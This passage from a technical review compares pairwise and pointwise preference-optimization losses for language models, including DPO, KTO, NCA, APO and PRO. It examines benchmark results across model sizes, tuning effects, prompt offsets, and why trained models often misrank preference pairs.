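| Forward KL | 26.7%, 26.4% | 0.30 | 28.4%, 27.5% | 0.89 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons. At 7B, its leads for AlphaPO and forward KL were about as large as the variation between random seeds. At 14B they were well above that variation, and the lead grew with model size on all three scores.

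However, neither of the added scores suits a pointwise loss, because both are always negative. This is because a probability is below 1 in the AlphaPO formula and a ratio of probabilities is positive in the other. Binary cross-entropy pushes the scores of chosen responses towards positive values, which they can never reach. Because $\sigma(r_w)$ and $\sigma(r_l)$ both stay below one half, the total score gradient $G(x)$ is negative for every pair. The net effect of the loss is therefore always to push the scores for a prompt upwards, whatever the capacity of the model. Some of the pointwise disadvantage with these scores may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which a larger model could not fix. The comparison of ORPO with ASFT does not have this problem, because log-odds can be positive or negative.

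The best α for the pointwise version of AlphaPO at 14B was 0.5, the smallest value the researchers tried at that size, so a smaller one might have reduced the lead of 2.35 points.

### How small is the gap at 3B?

Both accounts of model size start from the observation that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses made little difference in Llama 3.2 3B. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with permutation tests on the two Llama models. The eight losses can be divided into a first and a second group of four in 70 ways. The p-value is the share of these groupings in which the first group leads the second by at least as much as the pairwise losses led the pointwise ones. Its minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014, which it reaches when all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones.

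| Measure | Lead at 3B | p at 3B | Lead at 8B | p at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

At 3B, every pairwise loss is already ahead of every pointwise loss on two of the four measures, which gives the smallest p-value the test allows, although the researchers call the 3B results mixed. The confidence intervals of individual losses overlap at 3B, which is compatible with a consistent difference between the groups. The four measures are computed on the same trained models, so the low p-values, two at 3B and four at 8B, should not be counted as independent evidence.

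The same test gives 0.49 for summarization. For the mathematics averages, it gives 0.043 at 7B, where the researchers saw no real difference, and 0.014 at 14B.

Whether the gap grows also depends on how one measures it. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise lead rises from 1.40 points at 3B to 4.85 at 8B, but the scores also roughly triple. The ratio of the pairwise mean to the pointwise mean barely changes, from about 1.27 at 3B to 1.32 at 8B. If pairwise losses gave every model about 30% more wins on this benchmark, the lead in points would grow with any improvement in the model, whether or not it came from greater capacity.

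The length-controlled win rate does not fit that explanation, because its ratio rises from 1.05 at 3B to 1.23 at 8B. MT-Bench shows the same pattern, with practically equal means at 3B and a ratio of 1.05 at 8B. These results are some evidence that the relative advantage is larger in the 8B model, but Arena-Hard and the raw win rate make it hard to say that the advantage is absent at 3B. In both models, pairwise training leads by more on the raw win rate than on the length-controlled one, which suggests that it also produces longer answers and that the judge rewards them.

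### Easy, intermediate and hard tasks

The ICML account depends on sorting the experiments by difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat summarization as easy for the 3B model, and general instructions as hard for the 3B model but intermediate for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had some grounds for separating the two tasks before seeing the gaps, since their description of the set-up calls summarization relatively simple and general instructions more challenging. But they give no measure of difficulty, apart from the gap that the categories are meant to explain, that would make general instructions hard for the 3B model and intermediate for the 8B model.

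Each model's score after SFT, before any preference training, could serve as an independent measure. The length-controlled win rate at that stage was 5.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, 6.9% for Mistral 7B and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the four losses available on all three models in the table above, the leads were 0.4, 1.8 and 4.7 points, in the same order. Mistral is close in size to the 8B model, but its starting score is closer to that of the 3B model, and its lead lies between the other two. Starting score therefore seems to predict the lead better than size does, though three models are too few to establish this. All three also lie on the part of the scale where the gap grows under both accounts.

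Giving a model less SFT also weakens it without changing its size. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and then applied each loss. With more than 5% of the data, the pairwise losses generally did better. With less, the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses was less clear. At 3%, ASFT beat the other pointwise losses as well as ORPO and SimPO, and only DPO and IPO did better. This slightly favours the ICML account, because the pattern changed while the number of parameters stayed the same. However, the researchers reused the β values and learning rates that were best after full SFT, and these may have suited the weaker models less well for some losses than for others.

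The mathematics benchmarks range from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition questions that the models almost never solve (AIME). The table shows the pairwise lead on each benchmark, because the averages hide any difference between easy and hard problems.

| Benchmark | Mean score at 14B | Lead at 7B | Lead at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MATH500 | 52.7% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
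| AMC23 | 26.0% | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| MinervaMath | 21.2% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| AIME24 | 2.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AIME25 | 0.9% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 14B, the lead is largest on benchmarks of medium difficulty and nearly vanishes on the easiest and hardest. From 7B to 14B, it grows on MATH500 but shrinks on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. The ICML account, unlike the February account, predicts that the lead will shrink on an easy task as the model grows.

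The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses must shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%, which explains some of this pattern. On AIME, the models solve too few problems for a comparison. On GSM8K, the limit explains only part of the decline. The pairwise advantage there still falls from 6% to 2% when measured in odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones), which correct for the nearness of 100%. On MATH500, the advantage in odds rises from 9% to 16%. At 14B, the pairwise losses lead on GSM8K only because ASFT lowers the pointwise average. The other three pointwise losses average 87.2%, above the pairwise mean of 86.7%.

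This supports the ICML account only indirectly. Each model was trained once on a single set of preference pairs and then evaluated on all six tests. The capacity argument is about how hard those pairs are to fit, whereas GSM8K is an easy test given to a model trained on a mixture of problems. A direct test would be to train the 14B model, or a larger one, on an easy set of preferences such as the summarization data.

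### Prompt offsets in the trained models

If pointwise losses do worse because they spend capacity on prompt offsets, models trained with these losses should have smaller offsets. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this by computing ICC₁, the measure of between-prompt variation from the small-network experiment, for the best Llama model trained with each loss.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in quality, ICC₁ was higher for the pairwise losses, as the mechanism implies. On the 3B model, the results were mixed for both tasks. For general instructions, mixed results agree with the ICML account, under which a weak model cannot remove much of the offset. For summarization they are a problem, because the researchers liken that setting to their larger networks, in which pointwise losses did lower ICC₁. If summarization is similarly easy for the 3B model, pointwise losses should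 clearly lower its ICC₁ too.

The tiny values of β may explain the discrepancy. On summarization, the best β was 0.0001 for NCA and 0.00003 for Cal-DPO, so the push on the offset may have been too weak to have a visible effect. But the best values on Llama 3.1 8B were also tiny, so the push may have been too weak there too.

Even the result for the 8B model is a correlation, and it does not show that removing the offset made the model worse at anything else. The benchmarks all test the text that a model writes, so none of them measures ranking accuracy. A model that underfits under a pointwise loss would rank a larger share of its training pairs in the wrong order. Measuring that share for each loss at each model size would test the capacity argument more directly than any win rate.

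### A later comparison with default settings

Li (2026) reached a very different conclusion about loss functions in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on pairs made from their own answers to GSM8K problems, then tested them on GSM8K. At 1.5B, Li compared 20 preference losses with five runs each, including five of the eight losses covered here, along with an APO variant and KTO.

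| Loss | Kind | GSM8K accuracy at 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 53.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 52.4% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 52.2% |
| KTO | pointwise, from unpaired responses | 50.5% |
| DPO | pairwise | 49.8% |
| APO variant | pointwise | 48.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 38.2% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no loss significantly better than DPO and only one, SimPO, significantly worse. Pairwise losses are at both the top and the bottom of the table. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 percentage point, and model size a difference of about 50.

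Pairwise losses did not lead in Li's test of a 1.5B model, which is compatible with both accounts. The evidence is weak because Li used each method's default settings. SimPO's were β = 0.1 and a margin of γ = 0.5, so the chosen response must have an average log-probability per token 5 higher than the rejected one just to meet the margin, which corresponds to tokens about 148 times as probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO's best β on the 7B and 14B Qwen models was 20, which is 200 times as large. ORPO's first place is also hard to interpret, since Li lists it as a loss with SFT built in, and plain SFT beat every offline preference loss in Li's main comparison at that size.

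Li compared KTO with three of the pairwise losses across model sizes. KTO was 2.1 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B and 0.9 ahead at 3B, but at 7B it was 3.6 points behind DPO, 1.1 behind IPO and 5.6 behind SimPO. The pairwise lead again appears to grow with size, but Li's explanation has more to do with formatting. The 3B model often failed to give its answers in the required form, so it scored very low, and the 7B models trained with different losses differed in how reliably they used that form.

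Li also trained the 7B models differently from the smaller ones, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. To see whether this mattered, Li trained the 3B model with and without LoRA using SFT, DPO and SimPO, and accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points. Li did not run the same comparison with a pointwise loss. That comparison would be informative because LoRA limits how much training can change a model but leaves its size the same.

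Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all eight losses on a model above 14 billion parameters, or with responses that the model writes during training. For training on such responses, Gorbatovski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Calandriello and colleagues on contrastive and non-contrastive losses, and they leave extending their own framework to future research.

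## Studies in which pointwise losses match or beat pairwise ones

Four papers from 2024 conflict with the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Each reported that a pointwise loss matched or beat DPO. One reported a lead of more than ten points, and another tested models of up to 30 billion parameters. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 reproduce some of these results and contradict others. Pointwise losses have tended to do best on reasoning tests, and in models that had not yet been trained to imitate answers like the chosen ones.

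### KTO and DPO from 1B to 30B parameters

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned the idea into a loss on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

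The score $r$ is the log-ratio, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The reference level $z_0$ is in principle the average log-ratio of the responses the current model would write to the prompt. If $z_0$ is zero, the two terms for a preference pair add up to the APO-Zero loss plus 1.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single examples and trained four Pythia models (1.4B to 12B) and three Llama models (7B, 13B and 30B). They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the SFT target answers. When SFT came first, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7B and 30B. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models, so the researchers suggested that a model needs a minimum capacity before they perform differently. This resembles the February 2025 account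 of Gorbatovski and colleagues, except that here the pointwise loss does better on the larger models.

Ethayarajh and colleagues took a 7B model that had already been through SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback. It solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. They also tried several changes to the loss.

| Loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 39.0% | 46.3% |
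| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with $-\log\sigma$ instead of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5% | 43.2% |

KTO beat DPO even with half the data and no pairs. But binary cross-entropy with a reference level (the last row) is also a pointwise loss, and it did little better than DPO on GSM8K and slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of KTO's lead therefore seems to come from the shape of $1-\sigma$, which flattens at both ends, rather than from scoring the responses separately. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. If there were 200, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the effect of removing $z_0$ is uncertain, but the gap between KTO and DPO is still hard to explain by chance.

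Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect the flat ends to make KTO underfit in some cases. With β at 1, a desirable response that scores 5 below the reference level gets an upward push of 0.007 from KTO, compared with 0.993 from binary cross-entropy. KTO in effect ignores such examples, which helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if they are correct and difficult. They therefore expect DPO to do better on preferences with little noise and few contradictions, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data when KTO underfits. This kind of underfitting comes from a vanishing gradient and could occur even in a model with ample capacity.

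They also offer a theorem about contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. With β at 0.1, the best DPO solution still makes the minority's answer more probable if the reference model gave it more than 58 times the probability of the majority's. A KTO update raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's, but so does a DPO update that starts from the reference model. The theorem compares DPO's final solution with the direction of a KTO update, so it doesn't show that KTO's final solution would be better.

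### One reference level for many prompts

In training, KTO uses one reference level for all the prompts in a batch, so the level does not correct for offsets between those prompts. KTO's definition gives each prompt its own level, but computing these would require the model to write new responses throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes another shortcut, in which gradients skip some factors of KTO's stated loss, so training does not fully optimize it.

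*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) also uses a shared level. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) starts from a binary cross-entropy loss that takes β times the log-ratio as the score and is an upper bound on the DPO loss. It then subtracts a level δ from every score. This level is halfway between the average scores of the desirable and undesirable responses, and is updated with a moving average.

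They tested the subtraction separately on preference pairs, using a 1.6B StableLM model and Mistral 7B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH (comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness). Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. With the shared level subtracted, it performed about as well as DPO and was ahead in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. KTO improved results on Anthropic-HH only about half as much as DPO did.

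A shared level cannot do everything that a separate offset for each prompt can. As in the earlier calculation with a free shift for each prompt, Jung and colleagues find that the best δ for a pair is the midpoint of its own two scores. With $b$ again for the midpoint and $d$ for the gap, both now including the factor β, the term that separates the cross-entropy bound from the DPO loss is

$$e^{-(b + d/2 - \delta)} + e^{\,b - d/2 - \delta} = 2e^{-d/2}\cosh(b - \delta)$$

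If the midpoints follow a normal distribution with variance $V_b$ and δ is their mean, the average of $\cosh(b-\delta)$ is $e^{V_b/2}$. The term is then 1.65 times as large as it would be with separate levels if the standard deviation between prompts is 1, and 90 times as large if it is 3. At the tiny values of β that worked best for several pointwise losses in the previous section, $V_b$ may be so small that a shared level is nearly as good as separate ones.

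In the earlier example, where one pair has scores of 5 and 4 and the other has −1 and −2, the average cross-entropy per pair is 2.73. Subtracting the shared level of 1.5 from every score reduces it only to 2.61, whereas subtracting each pair's own midpoint reduces it to 0.95. Subtracting a shared level corrects drift that affects all prompts alike, but it doesn't change the differences between prompts. ICC₁, which Gorbatovski and colleagues used to measure prompt offsets, reflects those differences and not the drift.

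This makes the result of Jung and colleagues evidence against the capacity argument. If one number for all prompts was enough for cross-entropy to match DPO, differences between prompts can't have caused most of cross-entropy's deficit in those models. The evidence is limited, though, because Jung and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for every loss. Tuning β might have closed some of the same gap, as it did for ASFT.

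### Why the chosen response can become less probable

Ignoring the common level of the two scores is a problem in a language model, where a response's score also depends on its probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses from 0 to −20 and −70, respectively. The scaled gap is 5, so the DPO loss is only 0.007, although the chosen response is now about two billionths as probable as before. Log-ratios of 25 and −25 would give the same loss.

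Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. After SFT, the probabilities of both responses are far higher than those of meaningless text, so updates on other examples can easily lower them through forgetting. The DPO gradient does not reliably reverse this drop, because it is proportional to $\sigma(\beta r_l - \beta r_w)$, which approaches zero as the gap between $r_w$ and $r_l$ widens, however improbable both responses have become. They also cite other researchers who identify further causes in the training process. For example, when the two responses are similar, updates that lower the probability of the rejected one may lower that of the chosen one too.

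When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the scores of the chosen responses rose and then fell continuously under DPO but stayed positive throughout under NCA. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports a similar pattern for DPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where scores on held-out pairs were high early in training and low later. Developers have responded to this decline by adding a term to the loss. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the Llama developers combine DPO with an SFT-style term that preserves the probability of the chosen response.

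Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the limited set of responses that DPO compares. They rewrite the ideal DPO loss as a term that rewards preferred responses plus a regularizer that keeps the model close to the reference model. The regularizer needs no preference labels and ideally covers every possible pair of responses. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the labelled pair, so the loss doesn't change if the probabilities of both responses rise or fall by the same factor. With the full regularizer, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio of trained-model to reference-model probability, and any optimal solution gives the chosen response a higher ratio and the rejected response a lower one.

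Their method, PRO, approximates the full regularizer by treating all the other responses as a single third response that ties with both labelled ones. The score of this third response is practically zero, and setting it to zero gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO-P}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta r_y) + \log\sigma(-\beta r_y)\big]$$

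For log-ratios of −20 and −70 this loss is 4.63, compared with 2.66 for 25 and −25. Guo and colleagues describe PRO-P as contrastive, but this practical version is a pairwise loss with a pointwise penalty on distance from zero. Its total score gradient, taken with respect to the scaled scores, is the same as for binary cross-entropy, so at any given pair of scores both losses push the prompt offset equally hard. If that push were enough to harm a 7B model, PRO-P should do worse than DPO. The table shows the best results on Mistral 7B over a range of β values. (IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.)

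| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 14.6% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 13.4% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.06 | 29.0% |

PRO-P did better than DPO on three of the four measures and about equally well on the fourth. It also did better than NCA, possibly because it retains a pairwise term. If so, a loss can control the common level while keeping the direct comparison, and pushing on the offset does little harm at this model size.

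### NCA on reasoning and APO-Zero on revised answers

Concern about the falling probability of chosen responses also motivated NCA. Chen and colleagues expected the fall to do the most harm in mathematics and programming, where the chosen response is often a correct solution that the model should reproduce closely. They trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning, and averaged the models' results on eight benchmarks.

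| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |

Three sets of arithmetic word problems account for nearly all of NCA's ten-point lead at 7B. On one of them, SVAMP, NCA scored 65.3% and DPO 34.1%. The models' earlier training also differed: Mixtral had already been through SFT on the chosen responses in UltraInteract, but for Mistral the researchers used an existing SFT model. NCA raises the probability of the chosen responses, so at 7B it could have made up for some of the missing SFT. On Mixtral, NCA improved on the SFT model by only 1.6 points, and most of its lead over DPO came from DPO making the model worse.

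Gorbatovski and colleagues used the mathematics part of the same dataset, put their Qwen models through SFT first and tuned every loss. DPO then had the highest average of the eight losses, so its failure in the earlier experiment was not an inevitable result of using a pairwise loss on reasoning data. Chen and colleagues themselves found that DPO could collapse under some settings, while NCA worked across a wider range, which helps developers who can't run a large search. They thought DPO might be the better choice for general instructions, where no answer is uniquely correct.

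The experiments with APO-Zero suggest that the right level depends on the quality of the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* compares losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo minimally revised the model's own answers, and each revision became the chosen response. The researchers saved the model after each of 18 passes through the data and reported the best score on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. APO-Zero raised the score by 7.65 points and DPO raised it by 0.55. APO-Zero's lead was much smaller on a second release of the benchmark with different questions, where the improvements were 5.95 and 5.05.

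Raising the chosen response makes sense when it is better than what the model already writes. In UltraFeedback, weaker models than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses. On pairs from that dataset, the best loss on both question sets was APO-Down, which lowers both responses but lowers the rejected one more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Down}} = \sigma(\beta r_w) - \sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$$

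A drop in the chosen response's probability is therefore not always a problem. The survey of DPO also notes work in which higher probabilities were not associated with better answers and were sometimes associated with worse ones. Preference labels are relative, so they give a pointwise loss no information about whether a chosen response deserves a high score.

### Learning from unpaired feedback

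Pointwise losses can use data that pairwise losses cannot. Users of a chat assistant often give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt to compare it with. This feedback is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues simulated it by keeping one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, which removed 72% of the training data. Mistral 7B trained on the remaining data with a pointwise loss won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT target answers, against 60.0% when trained with DPO on the pairs. The 90% confidence intervals were about ±3.6 points, so they overlap.

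Prompt offsets are more dangerous in unpaired data, because the prompt may predict the label. Jung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes well but programs badly. Most thumbs-up examples then come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down examples from programming prompts. A model can reduce a pointwise loss by lowering its scores for all answers to programming questions, without learning what makes one program better than another. This shortcut fails in paired data because every prompt appears once with each label.

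BCO corrects for the imbalance by weighting each thumbs-down example by the estimated ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down feedback for prompts of that kind. After plain cross-entropy training on feedback about GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, the 1.6B model won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The shared reference level alone raised this to 13.8%, the weights alone to 14.8%, and both to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the 1.6B model on two similar datasets, and Jung and colleagues suggest that it may need a stronger base model when the prompts differ in this way. Their suggestion is consistent with a shortage of capacity, but BCO is also pointwise and succeeded with the same model.

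Pointwise losses can also tolerate some imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses, increased the weight of the rest, and still got better results from KTO than from DPO on Llama 7B. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses and trained Pythia 6.9B with KTO, the model produced repetitive, meaningless text, and its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was only 22.6%. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses instead, the win rate was 48.3%. A version of PRO for unpaired feedback reached 57.2% with 1% of the desirable responses, but only after Guo and colleagues strengthened its regularizer.

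*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, which don't generate text token by token as most language models do. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses binary feedback to adapt a model to individual users.

### Why the comparisons disagree

No single difference separates the studies that favour pointwise losses from those that favour pairwise ones, but tuning, data and metric all matter.

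| Comparison | Models and preference data | Tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, 1B to 30B; three human datasets | DPO's usual learning rate for both losses | KTO level with DPO after SFT, ahead on Llama without SFT |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B; UltraInteract | β search reported for UltraFeedback | NCA far ahead of DPO |
| Jung and colleagues | StableLM 1.6B and Mistral 7B; Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback | same β and learning rate for all | cross-entropy with a shared level about equal to DPO |
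| *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* | Llama 3 8B Instruct; GPT-4 Turbo revisions | same β and learning rate for all | APO-Zero ahead of DPO by 7.1 or 0.9 points |
| Guo and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic-HH; Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback | several values of β, one learning rate | KTO and NCA ahead on Pythia, mixed on Mistral |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B; three tasks | at least six values of β, usually four learning rates | pairwise losses ahead on average |

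The most thorough hyperparameter search favours pairwise losses, and it overturned the original ranking of NCA on mathematics. But poor tuning may also have put pointwise losses at a disadvantage in some studies. Ethayarajh and colleagues later found that KTO works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, so their main comparison may have understated KTO's performance. Guo and colleagues may also have understated it, because they used one low learning rate for every loss.

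Trying several values of β does not solve this problem. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two DPO runs, one with half the β and twice the learning rate of the other. Their losses on held-out pairs agreed to the third decimal, yet by the sixth pass through the data, one model's KL divergence from the reference model was about ten times the other's. A search over β at a single learning rate therefore changes several things at once, and two losses may need different combinations of β and learning rate.

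The choice of metric can change which loss does better, even when the models stay the same. In the Mistral experiment of Guo and colleagues, DPO beat KTO and NCA on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed them on MT-Bench and IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 is also the main benchmark on which Gorbatovski and colleagues found a pairwise lead. Results on Anthropic-HH also conflict, with Jung and colleagues finding KTO well behind DPO and Guo and colleagues finding it clearly ahead. Guo and colleagues told their judge to reward concise answers, which counted against DPO because its answers became much longer during training. Jung and colleagues told their judge to ignore length. The two teams also used different models and handled β differently, so the judge's instructions may explain only part of the reversal.

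Evidence on model size is just as inconsistent. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's advantage appeared in larger models, but Li found KTO ahead of DPO on GSM8K at 1.5B and behind it at 7B. On a second task at 1.5B, Li found that the two scored almost the same (26.6% and 26.5%). Neither trend is strong evidence about capacity, because Ethayarajh and colleagues changed model family along with size and Li changed the training method at 7B.

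In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, APO-Zero, which is KTO without a reference level, trailed every pairwise loss on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison omits standard KTO and BCO, and none of its four pointwise losses estimates a reference level during training. Adding a shared reference level to ASFT and tuning it as thoroughly as ORPO would show how much of the pairwise lead comes from a drift common to all prompts and how much from differences between prompts.

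## Causes of poor ranking other than capacity

Language models often rank preference pairs badly after training, but not necessarily because they are too small. With a pairwise loss and several passes through the data, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can learn the order of almost all their training pairs. Poor ranking can also come from the reference model, from stopping training too early, from unreliable labels, or from a loss that produces updates that are too small on misranked pairs. A cause can explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses only if it harms ranking more under pointwise losses.

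### Ranking by probability and ranking by score

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024; not the Chen and colleagues who proposed NCA), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often public chat models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. DPO scores a response by the change in its log-probability since SFT, so a chosen response can score higher than the rejected one and still be less probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prefer to rank by probability because the model generates text according to its probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead analyses the ranking by score, because the DPO loss compares scores.

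The table shows their results for four 7B models on pairs that several people had judged. The ideal figures are what perfect training would achieve.

| Model | Whole response | Ideal | Per-token average | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

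Accuracy on whole responses is below 50% largely because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the probability. Averaging per token corrects for length but leaves the models barely better than chance. Preference training hardly changed how models ranked responses, with Tulu 2's per-token accuracy going from 53.2% before DPO to 53.4% after. Model size also made little difference. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, reached 50.2%, and pretrained 7B models reached about 53%.

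To compute the ideal, Chen and colleagues solve the DPO objective exactly for each pair. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the chosen response, the optimal model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} - c, \qquad c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the reference model favours the rejected response. If three quarters of judges prefer the chosen response, the first term is 11.0 with β at 0.1 and 1.1 with β at 1. When $c$ is 5, perfect training therefore corrects the pair in the first case but not in the second. Chen and colleagues did not know every model's β, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10, and the table gives the median. The models fall short of it by 19 to 59 percentage points.

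These gaps could still reflect a lack of capacity, because the ideal accuracy assumes a model expressive enough to reach the optimum. It also assumes training on the test pairs, whereas the public models were presumably trained on other data. Finally, it treats a unanimous vote of four judges as a preference of about 99.9%. If the true figure were 80%, the first term would be 13.9 instead of 69 with β at 0.1, and the ideal accuracy could be lower.

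### A pair that DPO leaves in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic-HH and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen mostly because DPO had widened the margin between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

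The log of the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's is $(r_w - r_l) - c$, so the score gap has to reach $c$ before the order by probability changes. In terms of the loss, the condition is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Suppose $c$ is 20 and β is 0.1. For two responses of 100 tokens, the difference is only 0.2 per token. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.20 by the time the score gap is 15. The model now ranks the pair correctly by score, but the rejected response is still about 148 times as probable as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes more probable only when the gap passes 20, where the loss is 0.127.

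Reversing the ranking would make no sense for some pairs. In one of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues print, the chosen response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here $c$ is 457.6, so with β at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse the ranking. Almost any fluent model will assign a higher probability to a stock phrase than to one particular long paragraph, regardless of which response is better. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

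DPO's own score also ranked that pair incorrectly. The pair's loss was 3.05 at the best checkpoint, and a loss above the starting value of 0.69 means that the rejected response had the higher score. The models also misranked two other hard pairs, which had losses of 2.2 and 0.95. These pairs were hand-picked, so they don't show how many training pairs the models misranked by score.

DPO substantially improved the ranking only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. The same networks eventually corrected pairs that they had ranked in the wrong order at the usual stopping point, which is evidence that a lack of capacity did not cause the poor ranking.

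### The pull of the reference model

The condition above depends on $c$ and β, not on the size of the model. Under IPO, a model can fit a pair perfectly and still give the rejected response the higher probability. When β is 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so if $c$ is 20, the loss reaches zero, its minimum, while the rejected response is still about 3.3 million times as probable as the preferred one.

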